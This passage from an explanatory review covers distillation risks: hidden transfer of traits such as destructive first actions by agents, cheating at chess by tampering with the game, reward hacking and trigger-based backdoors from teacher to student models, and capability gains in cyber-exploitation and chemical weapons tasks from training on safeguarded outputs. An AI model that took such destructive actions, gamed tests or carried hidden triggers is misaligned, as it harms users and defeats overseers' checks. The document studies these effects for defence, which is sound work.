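5. The student faced 100 new tasks where either a destructive or a milder action was plausible, such as handling an account that had violated the terms of service. The score is the share of trials in which its first substantive action was destructive.

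When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both teacher and student, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The table gives the results for every teacher-student pair, including results for each of the three training seeds (repeats with different random choices) where the study lists them.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | Student average | Individual seeds |
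|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B | 3.8% | 33.1% | all above 3.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | 6.6% | 22.8% | all above 6.6% |

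For the main pair, the rate varies between seeds from 8.8% to 59.8%, and 1,500 trials can't make up for having only three students. When Dang and colleagues removed a single plan from the 8.8% student's training data and retrained it, its rate rose to 27.8%. The average of 35.5% is therefore a rough guide to what a fourth run would produce.

The variation between seeds also makes the cross-family result hard to interpret. The Qwen student's average rose by 9.3 points, but one of its three seeds fell well below the original model. Larger size does not seem to prevent transfer, which persisted at 14B and 32B in every seed.

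### What the controls remove

Some of the increase is unrelated to the trait. The biased teacher's surviving plans are about 9 to 14 words long and usually name one tool, whereas the original Llama model writes about 65 words and calls three or four tools. A student that imitates the short plans learns to commit to one action immediately, and the test counts that action if it is destructive.

Dang and colleagues used two controls to measure this effect. In one, the teacher had trained on random harmless tasks. In the stricter format-matched control, the teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They also built a multi-turn test in which the tools actually run, the agent has up to eight turns, and looking up a file or policy first doesn't count against it.

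| Llama 8B model | Destructive first, single turn | Destructive first, multi-turn | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, training on another model's short plans alone raised the rate to 16.4%. The 8B student of the 3B teacher scored 16.0%, so its whole increase could come from the format. The published controls cover only the 8B model, so this explanation can't be ruled out for the other pairs either.

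The multi-turn test, in which the agent could investigate before acting, gives firmer evidence. Both controls chose destructive actions about as rarely as the original model, but the student of the biased teacher chose them 24.9% of the time. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Subtracting the format-matched control's rates gives the best estimates of the trait's own effect, which are 20 percentage points for the first action and about 23 for the final outcome.

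Explicit instructions mostly suppressed the habit. On 20 tasks whose prompts forbade destructive actions, students took such actions 0–3% of the time in nearly every condition, but 14.1% of the time in one.

Two further settings provide less evidence. In the first, the teacher habitually used `chmod`, a command that changes file permissions, before considering alternatives. In four of five teacher-student pairs, the student used `chmod` first more often than the original model did. The rate rose from 0% to 45% in a Qwen student of a Llama teacher. This is the study's best sign of transfer between model families, but it is based on only 20 tasks and has no format-matched control.

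The other setting was TerminalBench, where agents complete real shell tasks. The teacher tended to give every user full access to files, and the researchers replaced each such command in the training data with a stricter one. The student's first permission command granted full access on 2 of 26 tasks (7.7%), while the original model's never did. Dang and colleagues say they can't distinguish this difference from noise with a single run.

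### Cheating, triggers and safer habits

Other experiments planted traits closer to those that worry safety researchers. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues steered a Qwen3.6 teacher to cheat at a chess task in which a model can win only by tampering with the game, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the rise.

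They also planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and never answered other prompts in French. In the agent study, the teacher destroyed things mainly when it saw a trigger phrase, but its students did not pick up that pattern, perhaps because the teacher had learned it only weakly.

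Both the chess students and the main backdoor students learned from the teacher's 32 most probable next tokens at each position, not just from its text. When the researchers used text alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. Someone who collects traces from a commercial API would have only the text.

Safe traits can transfer too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varies the teacher and the data separately and concludes that the teacher determines the direction of the change and the data determine its size. In the agent study, students of a teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them on 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the filter removed only destructive words, so these students may have just copied reversible actions they had seen.

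### The LoRA objection

All the language-model students described so far in this section whose training method is public learned through LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ directly, LoRA freezes it and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that hidden transfer depends on this limit. They varied the rank for Qwen2.5-7B students of a wolf-loving teacher. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of answers, while the students did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers updated all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared for every animal they tested.

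Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under the prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. In other students, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. They suspect that such a word, present in every training example, controls whether the trait appears.

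This is a strong objection to treating hidden transfer as a general property of distillation, but it doesn't fully settle the matter. The test covered simple preferences and 10,000 number sequences, and the theorem doesn't require LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, and van der Weijden and colleagues report that it no longer offers GPT-4.1 fine-tuning, so outsiders can't check how those models were trained.

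The objection only partly fits the agent study. Its students trained with LoRA at rank 16, and its single-turn training and test prompts shared a list of tools, much like the shared context that Nief and colleagues found necessary. But the main pair used Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences. Fine-tuning a teacher on deletion may plant a stronger trait than prompting it to love an animal, which could explain the difference. The most useful next test would be to repeat the agent experiment while updating all the parameters, which nobody has done.

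The effect also varied among the models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested. It was largest in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Replacing numbers with chess moves weakened it. Unexpectedly, one-digit sequences transmitted preferences better than three-digit ones, although they leave the teacher less room to encode anything.

### Drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues explain the effect as many tiny pushes in one direction. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, they define a preference gap, which measures how much more probable the response is under the biased system prompt $s_b$ than under $K$ neutral ones:

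$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid s_b, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k, p)$$

The gap can be positive or negative for a single number sequence, but its average over the biased teacher's responses is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Each training example shifts the student slightly along the direction that separates biased from neutral prompts. The student moves toward the trait if these shifts add up faster than the noise.

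The measurements broadly agree. For single examples, the gap correlated only weakly with how far one update moved the student (0.05 to 0.27). Liu and colleagues then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each. A group's average gap correlated strongly with its student's drift after 200 updates (0.77 to 0.85). Averaging over a group reduces noise, which by itself raises the correlation, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that the signal accumulates during training.

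They also tested the explanation by adding a penalty to the loss that applies only when the student's measured drift leaves a narrow range. The penalty lowered the Qwen student's rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% without reducing its accuracy on number sequences. In Llama, it reduced accuracy in the animal experiments by about 4 points. However, a developer has to know which trait to look for before using the penalty.

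In both the LoRA and drift accounts, the effect comes from a change concentrated in very few directions. Nief and colleagues found that the single strongest direction in the LoRA correction reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64, while Liu and colleagues could suppress much of it by controlling one coordinate. Both groups found that the effect varies greatly with the model and trait. More complex traits may need more than one direction. In *Beyond Owls*, the best steering vector raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, whereas the best student reached 59.8% and also gave some correct answers for counts higher than any in the teacher's training data.

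The main disagreement is over how often the effect would appear outside these experiments. On present evidence, hidden transfer probably poses little risk to developers who update all parameters and use a teacher from another family. Developers have more reason to test for it if they use LoRA and a teacher built on the same base model.

### Checking examples one at a time

When hidden transfer occurs, inspecting the training data is a poor defense. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's, and it did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. The agent study added a second model to audit the plans and told it to flag any that even hinted at disposing of something. The auditor caught all five destructive test plans that avoided the banned words, but it removed only 1 of 1,200 filtered plans. Students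 trained on the rest averaged 41.8% destructive first choices, no better than without the auditor.

The filtering may itself have passed on part of the trait, because the tasks missing from a dataset can reveal something about the model that wrote it, even when every remaining plan is harmless. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans across the three seeds, and the more plans it removed, the more destructive the student was. However, this pattern was not statistically reliable across the study's conditions, and the 14B and 32B students acquired the trait even though the filter kept most of their data.

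An example's effect also depends on the other examples in the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher was misaligned only when a prompt contained the name Michael. Training a student only on the number sequences the teacher generated for those prompts had little effect. When those sequences were mixed with clean ones, the student became misaligned with users named Michael, but almost never with anyone else. The clean examples apparently taught the student when the trait should not appear. Inspecting sequences one at a time could not predict this, and a developer who diluted suspicious data to make it safer could make the problem harder to find.

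Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the parameters instead of the text. Suppose one teacher writes $m$ datasets on different tasks, and each trains its own copy of the same base model, changing the parameters by $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. The skills needed differ from task to task, but the trait should leave much the same mark on every copy. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change and $S$ for the matrix of variation around it, they estimate the trait's direction as

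$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

which favors directions that are consistent across tasks over those that are merely large. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth. The planted animal preference disappeared with almost no loss on the task. When they pushed far along the direction instead, the model began naming the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait without guessing it first. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher, and it may miss a trait that appears only in some contexts. So far, they have tested it only on animal preferences in one model with LoRA.

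### Tests on reasoning traces

Very little of this evidence concerns reasoning traces, and most of it comes from number sequences and one-line plans. None of these experiments planted a trait in a teacher and then had it write long traces on competition problems, like those used to train s1.1 and R1's students. Long traces could make transfer stronger, because a thousand of them contain millions of tokens, far more than 10,000 short number sequences. They could also make it weaker, because the student has much to learn from them besides the trait.

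Egan and colleagues provide the clearest direct test of whether reasoning traces pass on a teacher's trait. A teacher model with a preference for one animal wrote short reasoning traces for GSM8K word problems and for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. After filtering out any reference to the animal, they trained students on 10,000 traces from each set. The students showed little of the preference when simply asked for their favorite animal, but more when also told to reason step by step. Egan and colleagues connect this with the finding that training and test prompts need to share context. A safety test that turns reasoning off could therefore miss a trait the student acquired from traces.

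*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, studies a more worrying trait, reward hacking. A model that reward hacks satisfies the test instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to hack, sampled ten attempts per problem, and kept only the honest solutions, together with their reasoning. They then trained models on these 146 examples without the prompt. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, but every model hacked more than it did after ordinary training on the data.

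Half of the traces mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, according to figures posted in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Filtering by the final answer let that reasoning through. The models may therefore have learned to think about the tests from text that anyone could read, not only through hidden transfer. The researchers agreed with a commenter that training on the answers alone would be a valuable check. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the traces.

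Including traces can also make a student safer. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn a visible but narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehave much more broadly. Developers can reduce this broader misbehavior by mixing in good data or by adding a prompt during training that excuses the narrow behavior, but this may only hide the problem. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the format of a code template.

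To test the role of reasoning, they told Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, as a game, and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on its answers to 6,000 questions. The instruction also appeared during training, as the excuse for the wrong answers. They then asked DeepSeek-V3.1 unrelated questions with the instruction still in place and counted the misaligned answers.

| Training text | Misaligned answers |
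|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the trace removed | 6.3% |
| The same answers with the full trace | 3.1% |

According to the researchers, a trace gives a harmless reason for the wrong answer, which is that the user asked for one. A student that sees only the wrong answer might learn to be deceptive in general, but if it also sees the reason, it can learn just to follow the rules of a game. In the self-jailbreaking study, by contrast, the excuses helped the student comply with harmful requests.

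However, training on the examples with the traces removed still produced 12 of the 15 points of improvement, so the traces themselves account for only about 3. Answers written after reasoning may differ from those written without it, and the empty markers left where the traces had been may have had their own effect. The benefit was weaker when the researchers used Qwen3-32B as the student. They also turned thinking off for the test, so the experiment doesn't show how a student trained on these traces behaves when it reasons.

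## Experiments on the transfer of dangerous capabilities

A student model can gain a dangerous capability without any hidden signal in its training data, because legitimate and harmful work often require the same knowledge. A programmer who can find a security flaw to repair it already knows much of what an attacker needs. Two experiments tested whether students trained only on permitted work became better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI ran one in cybersecurity, comparing full reasoning traces with summaries. Researchers from Anthropic, Scale AI and the training program MATS ran the other in chemistry, using only final answers. Both experiments measured the students' capabilities rather than how often they refused.

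### Summaries and full traces from the same teacher

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) includes a test of how much capability the company protects by showing customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model. Astra is the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

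The teacher model carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full traces. Both students went through a light round of RL that rewarded correct answers.

OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in software such as web browsers. According to Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*, a company blog post, the benchmark has 16 checkpoints in five tiers, and software verifies whether a model has reached each one. A model can therefore score 36% without completing 36% of the attacks.

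The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The budget is the amount of reasoning a student model could use during the test, measured in weighted output tokens.

| Test | Budget | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | before RL | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | about 520,000 | after RL | 26.2% | 36.0% |
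| ExploitBench | about 16,000 | after RL | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | before RL | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | about 520,000 | after RL | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces outscored the student trained on summaries on both tests, before and after RL. RL widened its lead on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points but narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) suggests that a stronger model's traces can give a student new patterns of reasoning, which RL then explores. That fits the results on ExploitBench better than those on SEC-bench Pro, where a longer round of RL might have closed the gap.

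The student trained on full traces scored higher on ExploitBench than the other student with a budget of 520,000 tokens, but lower with a budget of 16,000. Moving from the smaller budget to the larger one added 22.4 points to its score and only 8.2 to the other student's. The full traces seem to have taught a long style of reasoning that helps only when the model has enough tokens to finish. The large budget probably matters more for misuse, since a determined attacker can pay for long runs.

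### One student model and an interested provider

The two students shared a starting model and a teacher, so the comparison avoids the mismatched parent models that make many audits of R1's students hard to interpret, but it covers only one starting model and one training procedure. Repeats of the same training gave very different results in the agent study by Dang and colleagues, and 日本時事新聞 mentions no repeats in OpenAI's test. The full traces also contained more text than the summaries, so the students may have differed in the amount of training as well as its content.

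The news report also gives no score for the starting model, so the gain from the summaries is unclear. If the starting model scored 5% on ExploitBench, the student trained on summaries made 68% of the other student's gain, measured after RL. If the starting model scored 20%, the share was 39%, and hiding the traces would protect much more. A third student, given the same RL but no distillation, would show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

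OpenAI also has an interest in the result. It already hides its traces, and its new usage policies, which ban attempts to extract them, took effect the day it published the report. It supports US legislation to sanction foreign groups that copy American models' capabilities. Evidence that full traces are especially valuable strengthens the case for each of these measures. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because only OpenAI has Astra's traces.

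The test is still good evidence that full traces can teach more than summaries in at least one realistic setting, but it is much weaker evidence for the size of the difference. OpenAI did publish the small-budget scores, which favor summaries, and says it is continuing the tests with other student models and training procedures.

### Independent tests on ordinary tasks

Independent researchers have compared full traces with shortened versions, but on ordinary tasks rather than dangerous ones. In the largest comparison, *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), students trained on full traces always did better than those trained on shortened ones. The researchers collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers and had other models shorten them to 9–21% of their original length. They then trained four student models on the full and shortened versions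 and tested them on mathematics, science, medicine and common-sense questions.

One 9-billion-parameter student model answered 86.6% of the questions correctly after training on full traces, and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on shortened ones, depending on which model shortened them. A 20-billion-parameter student scored about 7 points lower with shortened traces than with full ones. Training on the answers alone gave the worst results and sometimes left the student unable to stop generating text.

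Griot and colleagues also truncated full traces to the length of the rewritten ones. Students usually learned less from the truncated traces, so a good summary keeps more of the useful reasoning than an excerpt of the same length. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a stronger effect in agents that use websites. Its student completed 41.5% of tasks after training with reasoning traces and 33.6% without them, but only 26.8% when the traces were cut off after 250 characters. The student may have learned to stop reasoning partway through.

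But Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) got the opposite result with summaries in *CoT-Proxy*. They studied agents on the benchmarks AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday applications, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes reported software problems. The students were reasoning models, and the teacher was the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. Every student received the teacher's actions, and some also received its full traces or two-sentence summaries of those traces. A penalty during training kept the students close to their starting models on unrelated prompts.

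| Student | Test | Before | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Actions and full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7.3% | 17.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 2.7% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 11.5% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 21.1% |

Summaries had the highest average in all four cases, although the lead over full traces was statistically significant only for the 4B student on SWE-bench Verified. The placement of the summary had a large effect. A reasoning model normally writes its trace inside a marked thinking block. Kopiczko and colleagues left this block empty during training and put the summary after it, then let the student think in its own way during the test. Putting the same summaries inside the block lowered the 4B student's AppWorld score from 34.5% to 23.4%,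 below the 29.2% for full traces.

This may explain much of the disagreement, because Griot and colleagues also put their shortened traces inside the thinking block. 日本時事新聞's account doesn't specify where OpenAI put the summaries in its test. If OpenAI put them inside the block, it tested a less effective way of using them, and the advantage of full traces may be smaller than its scores suggest.

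The length of the traces may matter too. The teacher's reasoning on AppWorld averaged only 124 tokens per turn, compared with 26 for the summaries, so the summaries had little to leave out. The trace of a long search for a security flaw may contain failed attempts and checks that a summary omits.

Griot and colleagues' results also support the explanation for OpenAI's small-budget reversal. Their students trained on full traces reached the 8,192-token limit on up to 15.4% of questions, while 8B and 9B students trained on shortened traces did so on at most 1%. Kopiczko and colleagues' students trained on full traces also ran out of space more often on AppWorld, but because they took more turns rather than writing longer reasoning in each one.

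Kopiczko and colleagues found that student models could learn from a commercial model even though its reasoning traces were hidden. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher and trained the students on only its visible outputs and the summaries its API returns. The 4B student's score on AppWorld rose from 7.3% to 48.2%, and the 32B student's from 11.5% to 59.1%. Without the summaries, the students still reached 35.1% and 44.4%. In another test with the open-weight teacher, a model that couldn't see the traces wrote explanations of the teacher's actions afterwards. Training on these explanations gave a score of 29.0%, almost the same as training on the full traces.

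A test with one fixed training procedure can overstate the protection that hiding traces provides, because someone who has only summaries will look for the procedure that makes the best use of them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) makes the same argument about defenses in general and recommends testing them against student models that adapt.

### Harmless answers and hazardous chemistry

The chemistry experiment in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used even less of the teacher's reasoning. It trained students on a safeguarded model's final answers to harmless chemistry questions. The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't show a reasoning trace. The researchers removed questions about substances that might be useful for chemical weapons, then tested the students on eight tasks about making and handling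 such weapons.

The students were four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, which other developers had already altered so that they no longer refused requests. The study therefore can't show whether distillation weakens refusals, but it isolates the change in capability. Using altered models is also realistic, because an attacker can remove refusals from an open-weight model too.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak and a strong model that the training closes. Let $m(W)$ be the weak model's score before training, $m(F)$ its score after fine-tuning, and $m(S)$ the score of the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. Then

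$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

In a made-up example, the weak model scores 1.0 before fine-tuning and 2.0 after, while the strong model scores 3.5. Fine-tuning has closed 1.0 point of the 2.5-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR is negative if fine-tuning lowers the weak model's score, and above 100% if the fine-tuned model overtakes the strong one.

PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap. A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 would also give a PGR of 40% if the strong model scored only 1.5. A PGR of 40% also doesn't mean that the student is 40% of the way to producing working instructions, since the strong model's own answers may contain serious mistakes.

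Averaged over the eight tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the training with roughly similar amounts of text from two other sources, the student model's own answers and chemistry textbooks at school and undergraduate level. Gains from these sources were small or negative, so the improvement depended on the stronger model's answers, not just on further training or more chemistry text.

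### Grading answers that nobody should test

Nobody could responsibly check these answers in a laboratory, so the results depend heavily on how they were graded. An earlier study graded answers by counting the expected technical keywords in each. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that this method detected only 10.5% of the realistic mistakes they added to good answers. It also gave expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal, all for harmless substances, much lower scores than answers written by Claude.

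They replaced it with a comparison method. A language model identifies the main steps of a task, then compares each step of the student's answer with the same step in several reference answers to find errors and missing detail. The differences determine the final score. This method lowered the score for 50.9% of the added mistakes and rated the journal procedures above Claude's answers.

Chemical weapons experts then judged 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks. They agreed with the new method's choice 88% of the time, with the keyword count's choice 75% of the time, and with a rule that preferred the longer answer 72% of the time. This agreement makes the gain in quality more credible, especially since the researchers also controlled the length of the answers. But a grader that misses almost half of the mistakes may still overrate an answer that would fail in practice, and choosing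 the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether either would work. The study provides good evidence that the students' instructions improved, but not that a person could carry them out.

### Stronger teachers, more data and closer subjects

Each newer teacher from Anthropic and OpenAI produced a more capable student. Llama 3.3 70B reached a PGR of 71.1% when trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus. This figure uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, and would probably be lower if measured against Claude 4 Opus without safeguards. For safety, however, the student's absolute skill matters more than its distance from the latest model, and that skill rose even though the student's starting point stayed the same.

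More data also helped, but on some tasks the student stopped improving after about 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000, the largest number tested. The early plateaus may mean that part of the training brought out knowledge the student already had. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* studied models that hide a skill unless a prompt contains a password, and found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the skill fully. The continued gains on other tasks, and the advantage of stronger teachers, suggest that the student also learned something new.

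The gains fell quickly as the training questions moved further from the dangerous tasks. These are the results for the same Llama 70B student, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher throughout:

| Subject of the training data | PGR |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 50.9% |
| Closest harmless field of chemistry | 33.7% |
| Same field, without practical procedures | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Another branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
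| That other branch, practical procedures only | 7.4% |

The difference between the two sets from the closest field is within the margin of error, but the drop from those sets to the other subjects exceeds it. The teacher's answers had a similar length and format in every subject, so imitating its style can't explain most of the gain. Among the more distant subjects, biology helped more than another branch of chemistry did, which is harder to explain.

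### What filters on single outputs miss

Both experiments expose a limit of safeguards that judge one output at a time. Suppose a filter gives each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ a harm score $h(x,y)$, and blocks any pair that scores above a threshold $\tau$. A dataset $D$ of permitted answers then satisfies

$$h(x_i,y_i) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } i$$

The student's gain in dangerous capability is

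$$U(D) = m(F_D) - m(W)$$

where $F_D$ is the model after training on the whole dataset. The filter limits each $h$ but places no direct limit on $U$. An explanation of one harmless chemical process or one security repair may be entirely safe, while thousands of them teach a skill that the student can apply elsewhere. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about traces from authorized security work.

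Unlike in hidden trait transfer, a chemist could see exactly what each answer in this dataset teaches. The danger comes from how someone might use the combined knowledge, which a filter can't detect when the teacher model writes each answer.

A stricter filter blocked a great deal of legitimate chemistry but didn't prevent the transfer. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a system with classifiers designed to block help with chemical weapons, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it. It refused 99.92% of their original harmless chemistry questions. They then wrote other harmless questions, and a student trained on the answers it gave reached a PGR of 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on the original kind of data from an unguarded Claude model. Because the questions differed, this comparison doesn't measure the classifiers' effect precisely.

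In slides about the work, Kaunismaa and colleagues describe open-weight models as willing but weak, safeguarded frontier models as strong but needing a jailbreak, and distilled models as both willing and strong. "Strong" overstates the ability of a student that recovered less than half of the gap. Still, the combination of willingness and added capability explains why the Frontier Model Forum treats copying as a safety problem.

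### How much protection remains

Filters still offer some protection. Training on harmful answers produced a PGR of 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for the closest harmless ones, so restricting the student to harmless data removed about a third of the gain. The real protection may be larger, because the researchers excluded harmful examples that mentioned any substance from the test tasks, while an attacker with access to a model without safeguards could ask about the substance they wanted.

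However, harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus produced a larger gain than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filtering out harmful answers can therefore reduce the gain from each model's answers while that gain still rises with every new release.

The sharp fall between subjects could also help defenders, because providers might need to restrict only the fields closest to a serious danger rather than all of science. Even that would affect many legitimate users, so Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest checking who is asking before giving access to some scientific capabilities. Before release, developers of open-weight models could also test how much a model improves after training on a stronger model's answers, and allow for stronger teacher models in the future.

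How much an attacker gains from this method also depends on the alternatives. A capable attacker would read specialist literature, for which elementary textbooks are a poor substitute. One of the models that generated the study's reference answers was open-weight, so an attacker might do better to start from a stronger open model than to retrain a weaker one. The four student models all date from 2024. Newer ones would start with more knowledge, so they might gain less from the same teacher, but they could still learn from a stronger one.

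Providers can address the limit more directly by looking at many requests together. A provider can't tell from one harmless answer that someone is building a training set, but thousands of similar questions from one account, or from a group of linked accounts, may reveal it. OpenAI now looks for such groups as well as checking individual requests. But a chemistry teacher, a software company and someone training a weapons model may all have reason to ask many harmless questions, which makes them difficult to tell apart.

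## What deployed models and reported campaigns show

Providers that search their traffic for groups of linked accounts report finding many, and they have named the companies they hold responsible. If they are right, released models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were trained on another company's outputs, and safety tests of these models could show how distillation affects full-scale models outside the laboratory. But outsiders can check very little about how the companies trained them, and the tests compare models that differ in many ways besides distillation.

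### The accusations

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies, including the same three.

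| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none listed | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | none listed | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
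| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none listed | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none listed | no count | |

Not every exchange with Claude produces a training example. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in RL, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as if Kimi had written them.

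The counts also change as Anthropic investigates. In June, it accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, CyberScoop reported. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that campaign from April 22 to June 5. The September figure is five times as high and covers a longer, overlapping period.

OpenAI described another operation in a September post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it didn't know whether the rest was connected. Those 16,000 prompts are far fewer than the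 millions Anthropic reported, but a thousand traces were enough to train s1.1. Both companies report that outsiders extracted reasoning that their systems normally hide.

The US government made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published in September. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

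### How well the attributions hold up

Anthropic has described its evidence but not published it. In February, it said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It also said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product roadmap. The accused companies could try to rebut these specific claims, but nobody else can check them without the logs.

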